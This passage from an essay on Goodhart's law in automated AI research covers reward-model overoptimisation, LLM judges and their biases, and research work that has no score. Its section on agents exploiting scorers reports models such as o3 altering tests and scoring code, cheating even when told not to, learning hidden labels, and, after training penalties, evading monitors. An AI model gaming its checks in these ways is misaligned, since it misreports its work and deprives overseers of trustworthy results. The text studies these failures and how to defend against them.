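Adaptive overfitting is probably a minor risk in language-model pretraining, where fresh validation text is plentiful. The risk is larger when each example is expensive, as with expert-written questions or results from whole models. In those cases, the safest check is Shin's, which scores the result once, after the search, on data that the agent cannot reach. The data can serve this purpose only once, because if a researcher sees a disappointing result and restarts the search, it becomes another validation set.

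## Goodhart's law: raising the score without reaching the goal

Testing on new examples of the same kind can reveal that a search has overfitted its validation set, but not that the metric measures something other than the goal, because the score will be just as high on the new examples. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Premise 5 of the checkable-work argument, that a metric still tracks the goal when a system optimises against it, holds only if this effect is small or someone notices it in time.

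### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can lose its connection to a goal.

The simplest kind is regressional Goodhart, where M is G plus random error, so selecting for a high M also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The winner's curse in a keep-or-discard loop is the same effect, where the error comes from the random seed. But the error can also be a lasting mismatch, such as a design that happens to suit five-minute runs, and rerunning with new seeds doesn't remove it.

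If the errors follow a normal distribution, this is a mild problem. A higher score still means a better candidate on average, though the real gain is smaller than the measured one. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are more common than equally large real gains, M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scores. The bug that gave Meta's search agent a loss of exactly 0.0 was such an error, far larger than any real improvement could be.

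In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes M into a range where its old relationship with G no longer holds. Among ordinary chatbot replies, longer ones may be better, so a program trained to score them learns to reward length. A chatbot optimised for that program's score then writes replies far longer than anyone wants. The Auto-Research Arena programs that won at ten minutes and lost at an hour are another case. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

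Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises M by some means other than raising G, as when a teacher drills test technique instead of the subject. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a machine learning case involving Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

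Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The machine learning counterpart is a research agent that tampers with its scorer.

A more practical question for someone running an automated search is whether the metric omits something or an agent has exploited the scorer, because the first problem requires measuring more things and the second requires a more secure scorer. An independent measurement, with different code and new data, can distinguish the two. At Amazon, the agent's tiny groups of books were more coherent, and any correct program would have confirmed it, but the metric didn't measure whether customers could browse them. In the weak-to-strong study, agents worked out hidden labels from changes in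 their score, so fresh data would have lowered the score.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use its score as the reward when they train chatbots. Asking people to check the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a large reward model with 6 billion weights, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model to raise a proxy's score and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

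They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest proxy score. The amount of optimisation is d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R starts at 0 and follows

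best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. In both curves, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 10 answers has a gold score of 0.90, the best of 100 has 1.18, the best of 1,000 has 1.25 and the best of 60,000 has 1.16. Most of the gain is reached by n = 10, and the score falls only slightly past the peak because d grows so slowly with n. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger d, since each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

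Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than a good fit to the original data. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though the comparison covered only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

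Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the fall, since it would only make the gold score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They consider their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warn that the curves may not hold for stronger models. The experiment leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and the ones they would want on reflection.

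Later work added the amount of data to the formula and found the problem in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of people's. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

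Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion weights, and √ln M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Over that range, 500 times as much data raises √ln M by a factor of only 1.4. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the results are better evidence that the gains from extra comparisons shrink quickly than they are for the exact formula.

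All these proxies were learned from somebody's preferences or stood in for them. Validation loss after five minutes of training is a different kind of proxy and may not follow the same curve. But a search probably still can't detect the peak in the true goal from the score it optimises, because that score keeps improving past the peak.

### A good average with a damaged part

An overall score can hide harm that is plain in its components. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* calls it an inversion when the overall score ranks a damaged candidate above a sound one. Its example is a model of how much land burns in different parts of the world. The model predicted too much fire in several places where little burns, so the obvious fix was to add a term that lowers predicted burning. But that term can also lower predicted fire in boreal forests, which do burn. An agent produced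 two versions of the fix.

| Version | Overall score (higher is better) | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

If a region has 1% of the weight in an average, its score can fall by 0.086 and lower the average by less than 0.001, which small gains elsewhere easily offset. In this run, a second language model outside the agent's control reviewed the regional results, and the gentle version was accepted. Instructions alone had not been enough, since another agent whose prompt already required regional checks also made results worse in the boreal regions.

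The paper claims that in an inversion the overall score favours the wrong candidate, rather than just being noisy. Its example supports only a weaker claim, because it is a single clean run and the gap of 0.0007 is within noise, so a second measurement might reverse it. A keep-or-discard loop would still have kept the damaged model, because it acts on any gap, however small.

### Publishing the best of 27

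Companies can raise a public score without exploiting the scorer. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so luck could explain even the larger gap. Testing many models privately and publishing only the best raises the published score whether the differences are real or due to luck. If 27 identical models each had a 95% range of 20 points either side, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

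Scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes would remove that bias. Singh and colleagues instead want the organisers to publish every score, with no retractions, and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the dispute, but the test with identical copies is still convincing.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

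METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by altering tests or scoring code, or by finding the answers used to check their work. OpenAI's o3 did this, or tried to, in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR thinks the most likely reason for the higher rate on RE-Bench is that o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also be harder, and the agent software was different.

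These results count against premise 5, since RE-Bench consists of the kind of scored research that the checkable-work argument relies on. METR thinks AI research still has more robust metrics than alignment research, citing an architecture's loss and a kernel's running time as examples. But kernel running time is one of the scores o3 faked.

Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR tried four extra instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs where the instruction asked it not to, and in 14 of 20 runs where the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because when the testers asked o3 whether one such plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. People who attempted the same tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of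 only one who did anything similar.

By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, unusable. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended on how the evaluators counted the runs in which it cheated.

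| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure is the standard method, but it is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate and were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

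METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) linked the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, to the agents' interest in how an evaluation's scorer worked.

### What the remedies cost

Setting a quality limit beside the target adds almost no work if the program already calculates the number. Auto-Research Arena set such a limit on BPB, and a limit on each region's score would have rejected the aggressive fire model. But agents tend to let quality fall as far as a limit allows, as they did in the Arena. Using many limits can also reject many sound candidates. If each of 20 limits wrongly rejects a sound candidate 5% of the time, independently, the search loses 64% of its sound candidates or has to repeat runs.

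Moving the scorer to a machine that the agent can't write to prevents direct tampering. It takes engineering work at the start but little time per run afterwards. The contrast between HCAST and RE-Bench suggests that hiding the scoring code may also help, although the agent then loses information it could use to find honest mistakes. Neither measure stops an agent from learning about hidden labels through repeated scores or fixes a metric that omits part of the goal.

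Extra metrics help cover what a single metric omits. A second validation text adds little time, but fine-tuning every candidate to see how well it adapts could take longer than the experiment itself. If a program averages the metrics into one score, it has the fire model's problem again. If it keeps them separate, many candidates will be better on one metric and worse on another, and a person or a fixed rule has to choose between them. For reward models, Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining several proxies, or scoring pessimistically, reduces over-optimisation. But five proxies of equal size need five times the computation of one to score an answer, and they may share mistakes.

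Developers can retrain a reward model on fresh data as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new proxy, raises the final gold score by βd ln k. Going from one round to four therefore adds as much as going from four to sixteen, and people have to label new answers before each round. Adding rounds does not remove the regressional part of the error.

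Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did, can catch both omissions and exploits, but it takes the most human time. METR searched for suspicious runs by looking for abnormally high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods raised so many false alarms that people had to review the flagged runs. On one set of runs, the two methods found five real cases in total, but both methods caught only two of them. At ten minutes per transcript, a night of 100 experiments would take nearly 17 hours to read. Reading only the transcripts for the 15 or so changes that a loop like Karpathy's keeps would take two and a half hours. This would miss exploits that failed, but those don't harm the final result.

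METR warns that penalising the model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating also teaches it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR instead suggests repairing the scorer after each detected exploit, which adds engineering work before the search can continue.

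## Language models as judges

A fixed rule can calculate a loss, a share of correct answers or a running time, but no such rule exists for much of post-training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots on 80 two-part questions. In one, the chatbot had to write an engaging travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence started with the letter A. A program can check the letters but not whether the post is engaging. Comparing the post with a reference answer doesn't help much either, since two good posts may have few words in common. Researchers therefore often ask another language model, the judge, which answer is better.

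Benchmarks with an answer key can miss most of what post-training changes. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 conversations, its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%, but its average grade from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. They add that, with so little data, the model may mainly have learned a style that GPT-4 grades highly.

People can grade such answers, but a keep-or-discard loop needs a verdict on every change, and people are slow and aren't always available again. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models on executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the organisers lose access to those experts.

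### How a verdict becomes a score

| Form | What the judge returns | As a metric | As a training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The better of two answers, or a tie | Win rate against a fixed model | Training favours the winning answers |
| Single grade | A number, such as 1 to 10 | Average grade | The grade itself |
| Rubric | A verdict on each item in a list of requirements | Weighted share of items met | The same weighted share |
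| Reward model | A number learned from people's choices between answers | Average score, or how often one model's answer scores higher | The number itself |

Pairwise comparison suits detecting small differences, but comparing 20 models takes 190 pairings. Grading models individually takes only one pass per model, though Zheng and colleagues warn that these grades can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge is replaced. Developers also use judges' verdicts to filter synthetic training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). A judge's mistakes then affect what the next model learns as well as how well it appears to perform.

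### Agreement with people

The early case for using language models as judges was that they agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person's vote on the opening questions 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random votes.

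GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was close to 100% when one of the models being compared was much stronger, but about 70% when the two were nearly equal, as they usually are when a researcher tests one small change.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the same human votes and on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness instead of taste. Besides raw agreement, they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

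κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means it is perfect.

| Judge | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench (κ) | Agreement on JudgeBench (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% (0.45) | 75.1% (0.49) |
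| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) |

In two years, judges became far better at recognising correct answers, but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. That may be because people agreed with each other only 81% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Models that had a reasoning mode were tested with it switched off, so the newer judges may do better in normal use.

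I think most of the large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench comes from ties, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement. The raw figure leaves out ties, and the kappa apparently includes them. With three possible verdicts, correcting for chance alone would turn Gemini's raw agreement of 84.9% into a kappa of about 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.51. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

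Judges do much worse when they have to check how a research agent used its evidence. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best overall scores were 45.7% for spotting faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the quality of the final report. Several leading models detected badly formed tool calls fairly easily but had more trouble noticing claims that the evidence didn't support.

### Order, length and style

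Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for two similar answers to each question and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Among the judges Norman tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position preference, while the small model Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time, averaged over both orders. GPT-5.4 picked one position 58% of the time, so newer models aren't necessarily less biased by position.

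The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of calls. Asking again in the same order doesn't help, because the bias repeats. Qwen's verdicts, for example, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

Judges' preference for longer answers has been a bigger problem for leaderboards. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Length still affects the judgments of GPT-4 models, however. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports the baseline model's win rate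 against its own standard answers, which is 50% by definition with the standard prompt. The rate fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + instruction)

The model term represents the difference in quality between the two chatbots, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference for this chatbot. The tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. After fitting the formula, the program sets Δ to zero and recalculates the win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred this chatbot if the answers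 had been equally long.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues also limited how large φ could get, to prevent a new way of gaming the score. Without the limit, a developer could cut answers short wherever the chatbot does badly, and the formula would treat the losses as an effect of length and remove them.

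Correcting for length reduces the problem without removing it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they tested existing answers, and a model trained against a judge can produce kinds of padding that those answers didn't contain.

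Evidence that judges favour their own style is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to show whether the bias exists, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. A developer can use a judge from a different model family, but models trained on similar text may favour similar styles.

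In the extreme case, an answer with no content can score well. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) cites work in which "null models", which give the same fixed reply to every question, achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks. The answer is part of the judge's prompt, so its text can influence the verdict without answering the question. A search that optimises a judge's score could find such text by trial and error, much as training can exploit the mistakes of a reward model.

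### What judging errors do to a gain

Even a judge without any of these biases distorts scores if it makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from two rates, the share of good answers the judge accepts, a, and the share of bad answers it accepts, b. If a share θ of the answers is truly good, the judge reports on average

p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

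If half the answers are good, a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones accepts 45% + 10% = 55% of all answers. If a better recipe raises the share of good answers to 60%, the judge accepts 54% + 8% = 62%. The measured gain is 7 points instead of 10 because the judge shrinks every difference by a factor of 0.7, the difference between its two acceptance rates (0.9 − 0.2). This judge overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below two thirds and understates it when the true share is higher.

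As long as the two rates stay the same, the better recipe still gets the higher score. The researcher needs about twice as many answers (1/0.7²) to detect the gain, but grading them takes little effort when a machine does it.

A judge can score a worse model higher when a change to the model also changes the judge's error rates. Suppose a new recipe makes bad answers more polished, so that the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 20%, while the true share of good answers falls from 50% to 45%. If the judge accepts 90% of good answers in both cases, its score rises from 55% to 57%, and a keep-or-discard loop keeps the change. Judging more answers would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong decision.

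A sample that people have labelled can correct the score. Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

For the original model, (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70 gives the true 50%. Estimating a and b from the sample adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 of the model's answers as good and 100 as bad, and the judge accepts 90 of the good answers and 20 of the bad ones. The corrected score then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers.

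This margin is no better than ignoring the judge and counting the good answers among the 200 labelled ones, which also gives a margin of about 7 points. The formula is more useful when a researcher labels one sample and reuses the error rates for other models. It stays accurate even if those models give a different share of good answers, but only if the error rates stay the same. With the old rates, the polished recipe in the example gets a corrected score of 52.9%, so a real loss of 5 points looks like a gain of 2.9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one labelled sample between models can bias a comparison in this way, most severely when a − b is small. Labelling a fresh sample for every model avoids the bias but brings back much of the human work.

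### When the model is as good as its judge

Better statistics can get somewhat more out of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score over many answers and adjusts it by the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's on the labelled ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a version of this method is the best possible for yes-or-no scores, provided the labelled answers are a random sample and the estimate has to be unbiased. It makes n human labels worth at most

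n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the judge that accepts 90% and 20%, with half the answers good, ρ² is 0.495. The 200 labels are then worth nearly 400, and the margin of error falls from 7 points to about 5.

Their main theorem covers the case that matters most for frontier models, where a new model may be better than any available judge. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades.

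Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is also right about 90 of the answers. The judge might miss five of the model's ten errors and reject five correct answers. Half of its rejections would then be wrong, even though 90% of its verdicts are right. The squared correlation ρ² between its verdicts and the correct ones is about 0.2, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate only as precise as 125 human labels alone.

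In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Having the judge report its uncertainty as a probability helped a little, but not enough to exceed the limit for models near the judge's level. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates can save more. If it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The theorem therefore restricts judges much less when answers are substantially easier to check than to produce.

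Without human labels, the ranking of models can be reversed. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions where the key is wrong, correct answers count as errors and wrong answers count as correct, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Real models also miss some of the questions the judge gets right. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

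### Rubrics and judges of research

Judges do better when they have something definite to check answers against. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first solved the problem separately and then received that solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems by itself, but was misled by the wrong answers it was grading.

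A rubric helps a language model judge work that has no single right answer. People break a vague quality into specific, weighted requirements, and the judge decides on each one. Developers can use the weighted total as a reward in reinforcement learning, which extends training to tasks such as writing a report. Judges seem to handle simple verdicts better than graded ones. In preliminary results from *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), judges were robust on two benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts and more fragile on one that asked for a mark on a scale. A rubric-based reward still covers only the requirements people thought to list, and the model being trained learns to satisfy the judge's interpretation of each one.

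PaperBench applies rubrics to AI research. Agents try to reproduce a published paper, and a hierarchical rubric, which divides the paper into ever smaller requirements, measures how far they got. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) objects that people have to write and check such material for every paper, and that it leaves little room to credit a sound finding that the paper never made. Its own 40 tasks give agents data from published studies in ten sciences but hide the conclusions. One fixed judge then scores each claim an agent makes on the same 29 items, giving full, half or no credit:

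Q = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₂₉c₂₉

The weights w add up to 100, and each c is 1, 0.5 or 0. Evidence that a reader can trace from the data to the claim is worth 45 points, and tests of whether the claim is robust are worth 15. A test that the agent only planned gets no points, because the judge has to find results from analyses that the agent ran.

Four coding agents using the same language model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100 overall, with no reliable difference between them. They earned about 79% of the points for traceable evidence and 83% to 87% for novelty, but only 11% to 16% for controls and 9% to 14% for robustness. A developer can learn more from this breakdown than from the total. The project proposes feeding the breakdown back to agents so that they can improve their research methods without a person grading each attempt.

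Nobody has yet checked these scores against experts' opinions, though the project plans to. The judge was a compressed version of GLM-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, chosen partly to save computation. Its verdicts on controls may be reliable, since it can look for a control experiment in the agent's files. Judging novelty requires knowing the earlier literature, and the 85% score for novelty may mean only that the agents' claims weren't copies. An agent optimising for the judge's scores could gain points by running more controls, which would be real progress, or by learning what this judge accepts as a control.

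Automated review of finished papers also depends on what the reviewer can inspect. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for faulty methods. It did much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone, but someone still had to check its verdicts.

Checking a judge's accuracy can itself rely on a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 software directories, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39, so for most of the directories, a judge's accuracy score measures its agreement with another model.

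## Research work that has no single score

A judge with a rubric can grade a finished report, but someone first has to decide whether the question is worth asking and what a good answer would contain. Premise 6 of the checkable-work argument is that such work is a small part of AI research, or that the rest can go ahead without it. The table lists six activities that give researchers no number when they have to make a decision.

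| Activity | Main reason there is no score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The result comes too late | A topic's value shows in what other people build on it, often years afterwards |
| Deciding when to stop | The result comes too late | Only the experiments a researcher gives up would show whether they were worth running |
| Designing the metric | Criteria conflict | The quickest metric to calculate is rarely the one closest to the goal |
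| Explaining a result | Experts disagree | Three explanations compete for why random rewards raised a mathematics score |
| Forming concepts | Nobody yet knows what success is | Until researchers had the idea of contamination, a memorised benchmark looked like skill |
| Arguing that a system is safe | Experts disagree, and nobody yet knows what success is | The argument has to cover situations that haven't arisen yet |

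If the only problem is that a result arrives late, researchers can use a prediction in its place. If criteria conflict, someone can assign them weights, as *TruthInsightBench* did for its 29 items, but no experiment can show which weights are right. Neither method helps when nobody can say what success would look like, because there is nothing to predict or weigh.

### Carlsmith's division

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions: whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of settling these questions because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy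 or speculation about the far future, people can do neither in time and have to rely on thinking and arguing, and their record is much weaker.

The division is based on how people check the work, not on how much skill it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. He classes much of alignment research as normal science. He considers a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

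Ordinary machine learning shares more of these difficulties than the label "number-go-up" suggests. A program can check whether a number rose, but someone has to choose the number. After a change to nanochat's training data, the validation loss improved but the CORE score fell, and someone has to judge which matters more. Researchers also have to notice wrong assumptions. Repeating Kaplan's measurements with the same set-up would have given the same wrong scaling exponent, so someone had to suspect the set-up to find the error.

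Carlsmith agrees that research on making models more capable takes creativity and judgement. The scaling dispute is still normal science by his definition, since experiments could test the suspicion once somebody had it. That is fair, but the argument only covers suspicions that somebody raises. If a research agent reports no flaws in its analysis, there is no particular claim to test. Carlsmith takes some comfort in knowing that AI companies face the same problem in their commercial work and will spend heavily on solving it.

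### Agents on unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle work without a fixed metric. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when incoming data have drifted from what is expected, for models that make predictions from tables. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs for each paper. The original authors, grading as conference reviewers on a scale from 1 to 6, gave the agents' persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

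The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable too, and resembled the authors' early ideas. Problems began when early tests went badly. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. With more than 100 hours left, it tried no new approach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

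The agents also had language-model reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped a good deal with those of Kirgis and colleagues. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they never started over. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the program detected poor work or would have rejected any paper.

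The agents also had trouble judging when to stop. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. In a rerun of the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol instead used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money before it began testing its best candidate at scale. In a keep-or-discard loop, a fixed rule or a person makes these decisions for the agent.

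The agents didn't fake results, and they dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted those claims. In contrast, METR caught other models tampering with scoring code. The agents may have behaved differently because they had no scoring program to tamper with, though the models were also different.

Two papers are a very small sample, and both questions called for originality, which a lot of AI development may not need. The task also required agents to produce a paper, so they had no way to report failure. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the team discloses that some of its members have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias from either source can't explain why both papers broke the conference's page limit, or why one had no figures in its main text. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic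 had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### What peer review can show

Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary blind review. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

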